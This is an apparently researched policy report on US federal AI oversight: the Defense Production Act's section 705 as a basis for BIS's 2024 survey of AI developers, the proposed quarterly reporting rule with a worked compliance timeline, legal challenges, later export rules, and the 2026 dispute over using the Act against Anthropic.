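BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule. AGORA still listed the text as a proposal in March 2025, two months after Trump revoked the order on which the proposal's AI provisions were based. The proposal's identity checks were based on an order Trump issued in 2021, which the revocation did not affect.

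Commerce returned to the subject in November 2026 through export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from using datacenters in third countries to get around restrictions on chip exports. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that a datacenter will use their chips to provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Requiring a licence is stricter than requiring a report, but the rule applies to far fewer countries than the 2024 proposal, which covered customers from any foreign country.

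The limit in the new rule is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Halving the bits doubles an H100's speed, so it scores about 15,800 at either 16 or 8 bits, and the choice of format, which made the 2023 cluster test ambiguous, doesn't affect the result. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, compared with 101,000 for the cluster threshold at 16 bits. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also adds together the computing at "linked data centers", which share work across a network, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing customers' work between them.

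## The Defense Production Act as the legal basis

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed to expand military production during the Korean War, to require reports on domestic models and clusters. Most of the Act is about getting goods made and delivered, and critics disputed whether section 705, which lets the government demand information, covered AI developers. No court ruled on the survey BIS sent in January 2024 or the indefinite quarterly reports it later proposed. The government would probably have won a case about the survey because the section is broadly worded, but the quarterly reports were more vulnerable to challenge.

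### Goods, money and information

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three titles of the Act that are in force. Title I lets the President require companies to accept government contracts and fill them ahead of other work. During the pandemic, Trump used it to direct General Motors and General Electric to make ventilators. In 2022, Biden used it to make suppliers of key ingredients serve baby-formula producers before other customers.

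Title III lets the government make or guarantee loans, promise to buy a product, or subsidise its production. In October 2026, for example, Trump announced plans to spend up to $150 million on petroleum production, storage and logistics at refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

Title VII contains the general provisions, including the definitions, the expiry date and section 705. Biden's reporting scheme used only section 705. It required developers to answer the government's questions, but not to sell the government anything, give its orders priority or work with the military. Developers received no money under the scheme.

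### What section 705 authorises

The Defense Production Act's reporting provision is in the U.S. Code section titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. It allows the President, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to obtain information and require reports from "any person". The same sentence allows the government to inspect companies' premises, take sworn testimony and make companies keep records, which is much more than Biden's order asked for.

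The main limit is that the information must be "necessary or appropriate," in the President's discretion, to enforcing or administering the Act. According to the U.S. Code's amendment notes, Congress added a sentence in 2003 under which the power "includes" gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Section 705(b) also requires officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it begins and to make sure that no government agency already has adequate data.

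Since the Act exists to serve the national defense, the reach of section 705 depends heavily on what that term covers. The Act defines it as programmes for:

- military and energy production or construction
- military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations
- homeland security
- stockpiling
- space
- "any directly related activity"

A second sentence adds emergency preparedness and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure means physical or computer-based systems so vital that losing them would debilitate national security, which here includes the economy and public health.

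In 1950, the Act's definition of "national defense" covered only military and atomic energy operations. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, describes how Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, and critical infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model refers to risks to "security, national economic security, national public health or safety", which is nearly the wording the Act uses to define critical infrastructure. The drafters may well have had the Act in mind. Critical infrastructure is arguably where AI fits best, since a model that can find and exploit software flaws could help someone attack a power grid. Oddly, when BIS quoted the Act's definition of national defense in its proposed reporting rule, it left out the second sentence, which covers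 critical infrastructure protection.

Section 705 gives its powers to the President. President Barack Obama delegated them to the Commerce Department in Executive Order 13603 of March 2012, and Commerce passed them on to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In 2015, BIS wrote regulations for its surveys, Part 702 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Biden's order therefore told Commerce to use a power it already had. The 2012 order is still in effect, though Trump amended it in March and September 2026. The September changes, in the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act*, mostly concern which departments handle energy.

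Anyone who wilfully refuses a demand under section 705 faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that can spend $100 million on a training run, but the threat of prison is more serious. The government can also ask a court to enforce a subpoena.

Section 705(d) bars the government from publishing or disclosing information in a company's answers if the President considers it confidential or the company has asked for confidentiality, unless the President finds that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defense. Under *Confidential information* in the Code of Federal Regulations, BIS treats every survey response as confidential, so companies do not have to ask. The Under Secretary for Industry and Security decides on any exception. Under the U.S. Code, an official who wilfully breaks the rule faces the same maximum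 penalty as a company that refuses to answer. These protections are fairly strong, although a company cannot veto a decision by the Under Secretary to release its information.

### The government's argument

BIS gave its legal reasoning in the proposed reporting rule in the Federal Register. It comes down to four steps:

1. The Act authorises the President to make sure that American industry can supply the national defense, and section 705 authorises studies of whether it can.
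2. AI models matter to the industries that supply the national defense.
3. Whether those models are available, reliable and secure affects what these industries can deliver.
4. Reports on the models are therefore "necessary or appropriate" to administering the Act.

The first step follows closely from the Act's text, at least since the 2003 amendment. BIS also cited Congress's finding that the international competitiveness of American industry affects its ability to support the national defense.

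For the second step, BIS gave examples of AI already in use. Manufacturers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers were using it to make their equipment more accurate and manoeuvrable, makers of satellites and cameras were using it to pick out signals from noise, and cybersecurity companies were using it to respond faster to attacks. One of its sources was an announcement by Shield AI that its software had flown a jet-powered drone. These examples concerned AI in general. BIS predicted that dual-use foundation models "could" improve such products further, but named no product that already used one. This was the weakest part of the argument in 2024. It looks stronger now, because by February 2026 the Pentagon considered Anthropic's models important enough to threaten the company over the terms of their military use.

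BIS then connected each kind of report to a decision officials might have to make. Counts of developers and clusters would help them decide whether to stimulate development. They also needed to know how companies trained and tested their models because an unreliable model in a weapon could kill people. Cybersecurity information would help them judge which models were safe to build into military products, since an enemy might disable or manipulate a poorly secured one.

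The red-team results are harder to justify under the Act, because a model's ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon has little bearing on whether American industry can supply the armed forces. BIS argued that officials needed to prepare the defence industry for enemies who used such models, and might have to invest in countermeasures. That connection is reasonable but indirect. The statutory definition of national defence includes "homeland security", which would have been a simpler basis for asking about red-team results.

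### Whether the Act is limited to emergencies and production

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, called the proposed rule an inappropriate use of emergency powers and argued that AI was not an emergency. Prominent Republican officials had also called the use of the Act unlawful in the months after Biden signed the order, according to *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI.

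The Act's text does not support an emergency requirement. Mehra, who also thought Biden's use of the Act unlawful, quotes its aim of meeting defence needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". A bill that a House committee approved in April 2026 would let the President use Title I, the power over contracts, only in a declared emergency or disaster. Congress would have little reason to add that condition if the Act already contained it, and the bill would not extend it to the Act's other powers.

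President George H. W. Bush raised a better version of this objection in 1992, when he signed a renewal of the Act. He said that using section 705 in peacetime to collect data on American industry would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who owned and worked in businesses. He was objecting to the policy more than interpreting the statute, and the surveys continued. In 1994 BIS, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, assessed the artificial intelligence industry. In 2003 Congress amended the Act to expressly authorise industry studies, without limiting them to wartime.

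The main argument in Mehra's brief is about production. Mehra argues that Presidents have used the Act for tangible goods in a crisis, such as minerals, fuel, vaccines and masks, whereas Biden wanted "abstract knowledge" about a product that was not in short supply. But Mehra also describes orders on meat processing, baby formula and planning for future pandemics, and treats all three as unlawful. Because the pattern leaves out these counterexamples, it is weak evidence of what the Act allows. Bullock points out that Presidents of both parties have used the Act for decades for purposes not directly related to defence production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001.

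Nearly all of these examples involve Title I or Title III. They show what the government may order or pay for, but are a poor guide to what information it may request. Industry surveys always collect information, which officials often need before they can tell whether anything is in short supply.

A more serious objection concerns purpose. Section 705 covers information needed to administer the Act, and Mehra suspected that Biden wanted it for a different purpose, "informing future regulatory frameworks". As evidence, Mehra quoted the order's passages on discrimination, the labelling of AI-generated content and the displacement of workers, which come from its general statements of purpose and policy. But Section 4.2(a) has its own purpose, which is to make sure that "safe, reliable, and effective AI" stays available, among other things for defence and for protecting critical infrastructure.

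Still, the suspicion had some basis. Bullock, who defended the proposed rule's legality, also welcomed it as "an important first step in the regulation of frontier models". Courts sometimes examine whether an official reason is the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court stopped the same department from adding a citizenship question to the census because its stated reason appeared to be contrived. A challenger would have needed similar evidence that the stated reason for the AI reports was contrived. Showing that the reports might also be useful to future regulators would not have been enough, since officials can have more than one reason for wanting information.

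Mehra's alternative to Biden's order suggests that the disagreement was narrower than it first appears. In the brief, Mehra proposes that a President could lawfully require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Such an order would need a clear connection to defence capabilities, a specific threat and a tangible defence need. Biden's questions about biological weapons, software exploits and the theft of model weights come close to meeting that standard. Mehra objected mostly to the justification, and the one BIS gave in September 2024 was much closer to Mehra's standard than the language in the order's opening sections.

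Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a broader complaint in *The Defense Production Act* (2026), arguing that administrations of both parties have turned the Act into a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy. That may be a good reason for Congress to narrow the Act, but he also acknowledges by this argument how broad the definition of national defense has become.

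### Single surveys and indefinite reporting

BIS had normally used section 705 to survey one industry at a time. Companies answered once, and the survey ended in a written assessment. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation objected that AI developers would instead face "ongoing and indefinite" reporting, and Bullock agrees that this was new. The proposed rule would have let BIS keep asking a company questions, and change them, for as long as the company remained above the threshold.

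This objection applies to the proposed rule and to the words "on an ongoing basis" in Biden's order, but not to the January 2024 survey, which was a single questionnaire like its predecessors.

Bullock responds that nothing in the Act prevents a survey from being continuous. The text supports this, since a power to require reports "by regulation" and to make companies keep records suggests more than one questionnaire. The amendment on industry studies begins with "includes", so it gives an example of what the power covers without limiting it to studies. James Baker, a former federal judge, reached a similar view of the provision in a 2021 paper on using the Act to govern AI. Baker predicted that demanding information from private AI companies would meet "challenge and controversy", but wrote that "Section 705 is clearly written and the authority it presents is strong."

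The reports also had a different purpose from a typical survey. In the instructions for another mandatory survey under section 705, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told companies that it would use their forecasts only for "aggregate, statistical purposes". An AI developer's forecast would have been a plan to train a particular model, and BIS wanted to know about that model, so officials would have been monitoring individual companies as well as assessing the industry.

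That makes the indefinite version harder to defend under section 705(b), which requires officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry in advance. BIS could reply that it had done so by limiting the reports to large models and clusters and listing the main subjects. But the list was open-ended, and a court might have required BIS to tie later questions to its stated defence purposes. A successful lawsuit was therefore more likely to narrow the rule than to strike it down.

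The older kind of survey continues. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it and BIS would survey about 500 manufacturing entities on obstacles to using 3D printing in defence production, according to Newsroom America.

### Whether Congress had to speak more clearly

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question of great economic and political significance, a rule known as the major questions doctrine. Mehra argues that the doctrine could have led a court to strike down the reporting scheme, because compliance might be expensive and delay new models, and because AI had become a major political subject. State legislators introduced 694 AI bills in 2024.

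The importance of AI does not make every rule about AI a major question. A court would look at the power BIS was claiming, which was only a power to receive reports. Mehra does not estimate what compliance would have cost, and Bullock thought the rule would require little more than "an e-mail or two" every few months. Answering BIS's questions would have taken more work than that, but the cost would have been small compared with that of the training run.

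The doctrine is also strongest against an agency that finds a large power in an obscure or ambiguous provision. Section 705 explicitly authorizes demands for information, and BIS wanted to use it for that purpose. The objection would probably have succeeded if BIS had claimed that the same words allowed it to license models or halt a training run.

Mehra notes that courts defer more to the President on national security, citing *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), in which the Supreme Court upheld Trump's restrictions on entry from several countries. Mehra sees this as a reason to expect that a Trump order on AI disclosures would survive a legal challenge. Biden's lawyers could have made the same argument, although the reporting scheme applied mainly to American companies at home, where the President has less independent authority than at the border.

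### Compelled disclosure and the First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, so a developer could have argued that BIS was forcing it to describe the dangers of its own product. The Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) gives the government some latitude by allowing rules that require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information in their advertising.

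Much of the information BIS wanted was factual, such as where a cluster was or who owned a model's weights. Other questions could have called for opinions, such as how serious a risk was or whether a safeguard was adequate. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law requiring social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The judges thought the law probably forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects.

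But California published those reports, while BIS planned to keep its reports confidential. This matters because most of the harm in compelled speech comes from having to deliver someone else's message to the public. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the appeals court in Washington rejected a First Amendment objection to reporting investment holdings only to the securities regulator. BIS would probably have won on the factual questions for the same reason. Its case would have been weaker if it had demanded a company's opinions or later published the answers.

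### Why no court ruled

A plaintiff in federal court has to show a concrete injury of its own. An advocacy group or a member of Congress who thought the reporting scheme unlawful would have struggled to show one, because neither had to report anything. Bullock concluded that a lawsuit would probably have had to come from one of the AI companies.

Those companies had little reason to sue. They had already promised to share similar information voluntarily, and the leading developers that commented on the proposed rule asked for changes but did not oppose mandatory reports in principle. A lawsuit would also have drawn attention to a company's unwillingness to tell the government about dangerous capabilities. There is no sign that any recipient of the January 2024 survey refused to answer and forced the government to defend its authority.

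The quarterly reporting requirement never became binding, so courts had no final rule to review. In October 2024, Bullock expected the requirement to last unless the next administration abandoned it. Trump revoked the order less than three months later, and the argument over its legal basis lost its practical importance without being tested.

### The threat to use the Act against Anthropic

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and warned that he could use the Act to make the company provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Fortune (2026) reported that Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to allow unrestricted access.

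Hegseth also threatened to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which would have shut it out of defence work by forcing military contractors to cut ties with it. Using the Act would have had the opposite effect, forcing the company to take part. On the day of the deadline, Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) still described the use of the Act as a threat, not an order.

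The power involved evidently came from Title I, because Hegseth wanted a product rather than a report. The government could have used Section 705 to make Anthropic describe its models and safeguards, but not to make it supply the models or drop its restrictions.

Title I probably does not go that far either. A priority order usually requires a company to fill the government's order first for something it already sells. If Hegseth wanted the model Anthropic was already supplying, under a contract with fewer restrictions, the government could argue that this was the same product on different terms. If he wanted Anthropic to retrain the model to do things it had refused to do, that would look more like ordering a company to design a new product. Rozenshtein likewise concluded that the answer depended on exactly what the government was demanding, and that the statute's ambiguities "cut both ways".

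In 2023 and 2024, mainly Republicans accused a Democratic administration of abusing the Act against AI companies. Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, have since made the same accusation against a Republican administration. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Warren said Congress had not passed the Act to give officials "tools to extort American companies". The intrusion she and Kim objected to was more serious, because Biden had required companies to answer questions, whereas Hegseth was threatening to decide how a company's product could be used.

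### Expiry and renewal

Most of the Act's powers are temporary. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years, the first from October 1990 to August 1991. The second began when most of the powers expired on 30 September 2025, as the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explained at the time. Congress restored them that November and has extended them twice since:

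| Expiry date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Most powers lapsed until November |
| 30 January 2026 | Congress extended the Act in December 2025 |
| 30 September 2026 | Congress extended the Act again in early September 2026 |
| 11 December 2026 | The current expiry date |

The December 2025 extension was part of the annual defence authorisation act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The September extension was one line in a stopgap spending bill, whose text is in the Congressional Record (2026). That bill became law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Defense Production Act was therefore in force in early December 2026 but due to expire in less than a week.

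The DPA Modernization Act, the bill that would restrict Title I to emergencies, would also renew the Defense Production Act until 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 41 to 0 on 15 April 2026. It had no counterpart in the Senate as of August, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Section 705 may outlast the rest of the Defense Production Act, because its first sentence lets the President demand information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". On that wording, BIS could have kept requiring answers to its surveys during the 2025 lapse, when most of the Act's other powers were unavailable.

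## What Commerce collected in 2024

BIS issued a mandatory survey to AI developers under section 705 on 26 January 2024. Nine months later, the Commerce Department reported that companies had told it about their red-team tests, training plans and computing clusters. In their main public statements, officials did not name the companies, describe the test results or report how many companies had answered.

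### Who received the survey

In its proposed reporting rule in the Federal Register, BIS described the recipients of its survey as companies "identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models". It did not explain how it had identified them. Only companies that received the survey had to answer it, so if BIS had overlooked a developer planning to use more than 10^26 operations, that developer would not have had to answer. The rule BIS later proposed would have required such a developer to report without first receiving a survey.

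Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo gave companies 30 days to answer and called any unwillingness to comply "a red flag", according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. The department planned to send the requests soon, according to the same report, so some may have gone out after 26 January. Answers would have been due around the end of February. The White House counted the reporting requirement among the order's completed tasks on 29 January, when companies had had the questions for three days at most, so "completed" can only have meant that BIS had issued the survey.

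Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, kept a public tracker that compared such announcements with outside evidence. It rated the reporting requirements "in progress" because Commerce had not disclosed which companies had to comply and the order called for continuing collection. It had found no further conclusive evidence by 31 May 2024 and last updated its ratings in June.

It is also unclear whether BIS surveyed companies that owned large clusters but did not develop models. The proposed rule's description of the survey covers only developers, but Thea Rozman Kendler, BIS's assistant secretary for export administration, told a House subcommittee in May that the survey also covered "computing cluster providers" (*Statement of Thea D. Rozman-Kendler*, 2024). The difference hardly matters for the largest cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because they also develop models. It matters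 more for specialised companies that own chips and rent them to developers. The order required these companies to report their clusters too.

### What the survey asked

Raimondo described the survey in broad terms on 26 January at an event held by the Hoover Institution, a Stanford think tank. She said companies would have to tell the department "every time they train a new large language model" and share the safety results "so we can review it", as quoted by Stanford HAI.

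Taken literally, Raimondo's description would have covered far more models than the order did. Meta would have had to report Llama 3.1 405B, whose training compute was 38 per cent of the 10^26-operation threshold, along with every smaller language model it trained. A single questionnaire also could not provide a report each time a company trained a model, so BIS would have had to keep sending surveys or write a rule, which it proposed to do in September. The description was also too narrow, since it left out training plans, computing clusters and the protection of model weights.

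The law firm Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) summarised the same speech more cautiously, limiting the reporting duty to models trained with "a significant amount of computing power". But Akin also listed ownership of the training data among the things to report, probably by mistake, since the order covered ownership of the model weights.

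The survey's questions probably followed the order's list of subjects, since BIS wrote in the proposed rule that the survey had collected information "responsive to the requirements of section 4.2(a)". Separate evidence exists for most of those subjects. In October 2024 the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) listed three kinds of information that companies had provided, and Rozman Kendler had already described the survey's subjects in general terms.

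| Subject in the order | Evidence that the survey covered it |
|---|---|
| Training plans | The Commerce Department reported that companies had disclosed them |
| Red-team results | The same statement, and Raimondo's remarks in January |
| Large clusters | The same statement, and Rozman Kendler's reference to cluster providers |
| Security of training and weights | Rozman Kendler said BIS had asked how developers kept their models "safe and secure" |
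| Ownership and possession of weights | Only the general statement in the proposed rule |

The exact wording of the questions may be available. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency generally needs approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget before asking ten or more people or organizations the same questions. BIS has a standing approval for its industry surveys, control number 0694-0119. The proposed rule directed readers to a government website where they could look up earlier surveys cleared under that number, including background materials. If BIS relied on the same approval in January, the AI questionnaire may be there. If it surveyed fewer than ten companies, it may not have needed approval.

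In most of its surveys, BIS also asks about employment, finances, supply chains, and research and development. It may have asked AI developers about these topics too, even though Biden's order did not call for it.

### What the companies reported

The October statement is the clearest official confirmation that companies supplied the information. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) contains the same sentence, but one office almost certainly copied the other, so it is not independent confirmation. In September, BIS had referred to "companies that completed the survey". More than one company therefore answered, but it is unclear whether all of them did, or whether each reported all three kinds of information.

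It is also unclear which models the red-team results covered. In September BIS wrote that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The results may have come from unreleased models above the threshold. More likely, at least for answers given in February, companies reported tests of models below it, because those were the models they had finished. If so, either BIS had asked about such models or the companies had volunteered the results, and the government learned about models that the threshold was meant to exclude.

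Companies probably did not have to update their answers. The proposed rule would have required companies that had completed the survey to report any changes "since the survey", which suggests that BIS was not already requiring this. An answer from February 2024 could have described Llama 3.1 405B, released that July, only as a plan or an unfinished model. Meta and other developers might have volunteered later test results, but the Commerce Department did not give dates for the information it had received.

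By September, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was calling the exercise a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). BIS did not explain what it had learned from the pilot, and it asked the public how it should collect and store the reports. It also proposed a faster networking speed in the cluster test, but did not say whether answers to the survey had prompted the change.

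### What the government did with the answers

Raimondo was asked in January what the department would do with the information, and replied, "It depends on what we find." In May, Rozman Kendler told the House subcommittee that the data would inform safety and security standards for frontier models, which would make people more comfortable adopting AI, including in critical infrastructure and national defence.

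In September BIS put more weight on the defence industry's needs. A company challenging the survey in court could have quoted the May testimony as evidence that Commerce wanted the information to regulate AI. It would have been modest evidence, because Rozman Kendler described standards that developers "can adopt", not ones they must follow, and connected them to defence.

In 2010 BIS published a survey-based assessment of counterfeit electronics, after fake parts had caused failures in military systems. According to Rozman Kendler, its findings led to Senate hearings and to changes in the law on how the government buys and tests electronics. She said that BIS's current surveys, including the one on AI, would also produce findings and recommendations. But the Commerce Department and the White House did not mention a finished AI assessment when they listed the order's achievements in October,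 so BIS had probably not completed one by then.

Members of Congress had opportunities to ask about the results. *House Committee on Financial Services* (2024), a summary of the May hearing by the financial trade association SIFMA, lists questions about China, shipbuilding and critical minerals, but none about the AI survey. In June, Representative Jay Obernolte questioned Raimondo about the reporting requirements, mainly about their legal basis. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which opposed the requirements, published only part of the hearing, in *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024). In that excerpt, Raimondo defended the use of the Defense Production Act by pointing to the importance of AI, satellites and drones, but did not discuss what companies had reported.

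Rozman Kendler's written testimony to a Senate committee in July, *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2024), did not mention the AI survey, although the Act was one of the hearing's subjects. She asked for more money for BIS, whose budget Congress had kept at $191 million for two years, and wanted to hire more in-house experts in critical fields. BIS may therefore have struggled to judge, for example, a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It could have asked the AI Safety Institute in the same department for help, but officials did not explain who read the companies' answers.

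The red-team results would also have been hard to compare. AP reported in January that companies had agreed on categories of safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard. Two developers could both test whether their models would help with biological weapons, but use different questions, experts and definitions of a dangerous answer. A worse result might then have reflected a harder test rather than a more dangerous model. NIST's testing guidance was not due until July.

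Training plans and clusters were probably the more valuable part of the survey. The leading companies had already promised in July 2023 to publish accounts of their models' capabilities, but they had less reason to publish what they intended to train next or exactly how much computing capacity they had. BIS did not show publicly that the answers had improved its knowledge. In the proposed rule, it supported its statement about models in use with a public study by researchers at Epoch, and it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds. The range is wide for an agency that had already surveyed the leading developers, although BIS may have kept it vague to protect their answers.

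If officials did act on a model's test results in late 2024, the information might have come from the AI Safety Institute rather than BIS. By October the institute had signed agreements with two leading developers and begun testing major new models before their release. Its staff could run tests themselves, whereas BIS relied on companies' descriptions of the tests they had run.

### Why the public record is thin

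The Defense Production Act's confidentiality rule explains why officials did not publish the companies' answers, but not why they disclosed so little about the survey itself, because a blank questionnaire contains nothing that a company submitted. Eight days before issuing the AI survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced another survey, on American companies' use of older types of computer chip, in *BIS Deploys Assessment On The Use Of Mature-node Chip* (2024). Rozman Kendler later told the House subcommittee which five industries had received that survey and what they had to describe. BIS could have given a similar account of the AI survey without revealing any company's plans.

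The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, exempts information that another law requires an agency to withhold, so a request for the companies' answers would probably fail. A request for the questionnaire or the number of replies would have a better chance. The confidentiality rule restricts officials, not the companies, so a developer can publish its own answers.

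BIS often protects the companies it surveys by publishing combined figures. That is harder when only a few companies answer, because each could subtract its own figures from the total and make a good guess at its rivals'. BIS could still have reported whether the survey revealed any training run, cluster or dangerous capability that the government did not already know about.

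## The proposed rule for quarterly reports

Only the companies that received the January 2024 survey had to answer it, and only once. On 11 September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required every developer or cluster owner above the thresholds to report each quarter, without waiting for a questionnaire.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned to add the rule as section 702.7 of Part 702, its regulations on industrial base surveys. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024) noted that the existing regulations contain no automatic reporting duty. BIS never made the change, and in July 2026 eCFR's *Title 15*, an online edition of the federal regulations, still showed Part 702 ending at section 702.6.

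### Who would have had to report, and what

The duty would have fallen on any "covered U.S. person", which BIS defined in the Federal Register as:

- a US citizen or lawful permanent resident
- an entity organised under American law, including its foreign branches
- "any person (individual) located in the United States"

The word "individual" makes the last category hard to interpret. Winston & Strawn took the category to include companies located in the country, while Arnold & Porter's *Commerce, BIS Proposes Rule To Require Reporting From Companies* (2024) mentioned only individuals. The narrower reading fits the words better, but under it, oddly, a Canadian company training a model in Texas would not have had to report, although an engineer working for it there might have.

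BIS also did not mention subsidiaries. Unlike a foreign branch, which is part of the American company, a subsidiary incorporated abroad is a separate company under foreign law. *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, inferred that the proposed rule did not cover subsidiaries. If so, an American developer could have trained a model through an Irish subsidiary without reporting it, unless BIS could show that the parent was really conducting the run.

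The proposed rule required a covered person to notify BIS if it engaged in "applicable activities" or planned to do so within six months. These activities were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations and acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster above the revised cluster threshold.

BIS did not define "plan". A developer typically sets a budget, reserves chips and trains smaller test models before giving final approval for a large run, so it could have argued that it had no plan until that approval. BIS did define "knowledge", using a definition from export control law that includes awareness that something is highly probable. The definition would have had no effect as drafted, because the regulation never uses the word outside the list of definitions, but Winston & Strawn called it "ominous" and thought it might place a heavy burden on companies.

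### The procedure

A company would first have had to email BIS, identifying any applicable activities planned for the next six months. The emails would have been due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. Steptoe thought they could be fairly general, because BIS prescribed no format.

BIS would then have sent the company questions, and the company would have had 30 calendar days to answer. BIS set itself no deadline for sending the questions. If the email or the answers were incomplete, the company would have had 14 days from BIS's notice to submit a corrected version, and another 14 days each time the correction was still incomplete. BIS could also have asked the company to clarify its answers within seven days, or longer if BIS allowed it.

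Some of the existing survey regulations would probably have applied to these questions. Under those regulations, BIS can extend a deadline, generally by no more than two weeks, and can excuse a company in business for less than a year. A private confidentiality agreement does not excuse a company from answering, so a cloud provider could not have used its contract with a developer as a reason to refuse.

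A company that no longer had any applicable activities would have had to confirm this by email every quarter. After seven consecutive confirmations, it could have stopped until it had something new to report. A leading developer would probably have planned another large training run within those seven quarters, so the provision would mainly have helped companies that did one such run and then stopped.

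BIS was inconsistent about whether companies would have to report past activities. In its introduction to the rule, it wrote that companies would report activities from the quarter just ended as well as their plans, but the regulation's instructions on timing mention only plans. Arnold & Porter read the rule as covering both, which is probably what BIS intended, since the duty applied to anyone who "engages in" an applicable activity.

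### A worked example

Suppose the rule had been in force in 2025. On 10 March, an American company decides to start a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations on 1 August. The run finishes on 20 November. The company plans no other runs and has no cluster to report. The dates on which BIS acts are invented, but the company's deadlines follow from the rule.

| Date | Event | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | First notification due | It covers plans up to 15 October |
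| 22 April | BIS sends questions | The rule sets no date for this |
| 22 May | Answers due | 30 days |
| 2 June | BIS tells the company that its answers are incomplete | |
| 16 June | Corrected answers due | 14 days |
| 20 June | BIS asks for clarification | |
| 27 June | Clarification due | 7 days |
| 15 July | Second notification due | The run is still planned |
| 1 August | The run starts | |
| 15 October | Third notification due | The run is under way |
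| 20 November | The run ends | |
| 15 January 2026 | Fourth notification due | The run took place partly in the previous quarter |
| 15 April 2026 to 15 October 2027 | Seven quarterly confirmations due | The company has no applicable activities |

If companies had to report only current and planned activities, the company would send its first confirmation in January 2026 and its last in July 2027.

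The table shows only one round of questions, but BIS could have sent more after each later notification. BIS wrote in the introduction that a company with nothing new to report could tell the bureau so, but the regulation has no such provision. CCIA (2024), a technology trade group, was among those that asked BIS to clarify this.

In this example, BIS learns of the run three and a half months before it starts and has the company's full answers five weeks before it starts. If the company had made its decision on 20 April, the first notification would have been due on 15 July, only 17 days before the start. If it had decided on 20 July, BIS might not have heard about the run until 15 October, almost eleven weeks after training began.

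A company that settled its plans at least three months ahead would always have had to notify BIS before the run began, and most runs of this size probably take longer than that to prepare. But a developer might plan a run of 9 × 10^25 operations, find that the model was still improving, and continue past 10^26. Its first notification could then come late in the run or after it had finished.

The schedule was worse suited to safety tests. The company could not report tests of the finished model in May, because it did not exist yet. If the company released the model on 10 December, its next notification would be due on 15 January. If BIS sent questions a week later, the answers would be due on 21 February, more than ten weeks after the release. BIS might have received some results sooner by asking about them in October, but the rule did not require a company to report before releasing a model.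 *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, proposed closing part of this gap by requiring companies to report unforeseen capabilities within a week of discovering them.

### What BIS could ask

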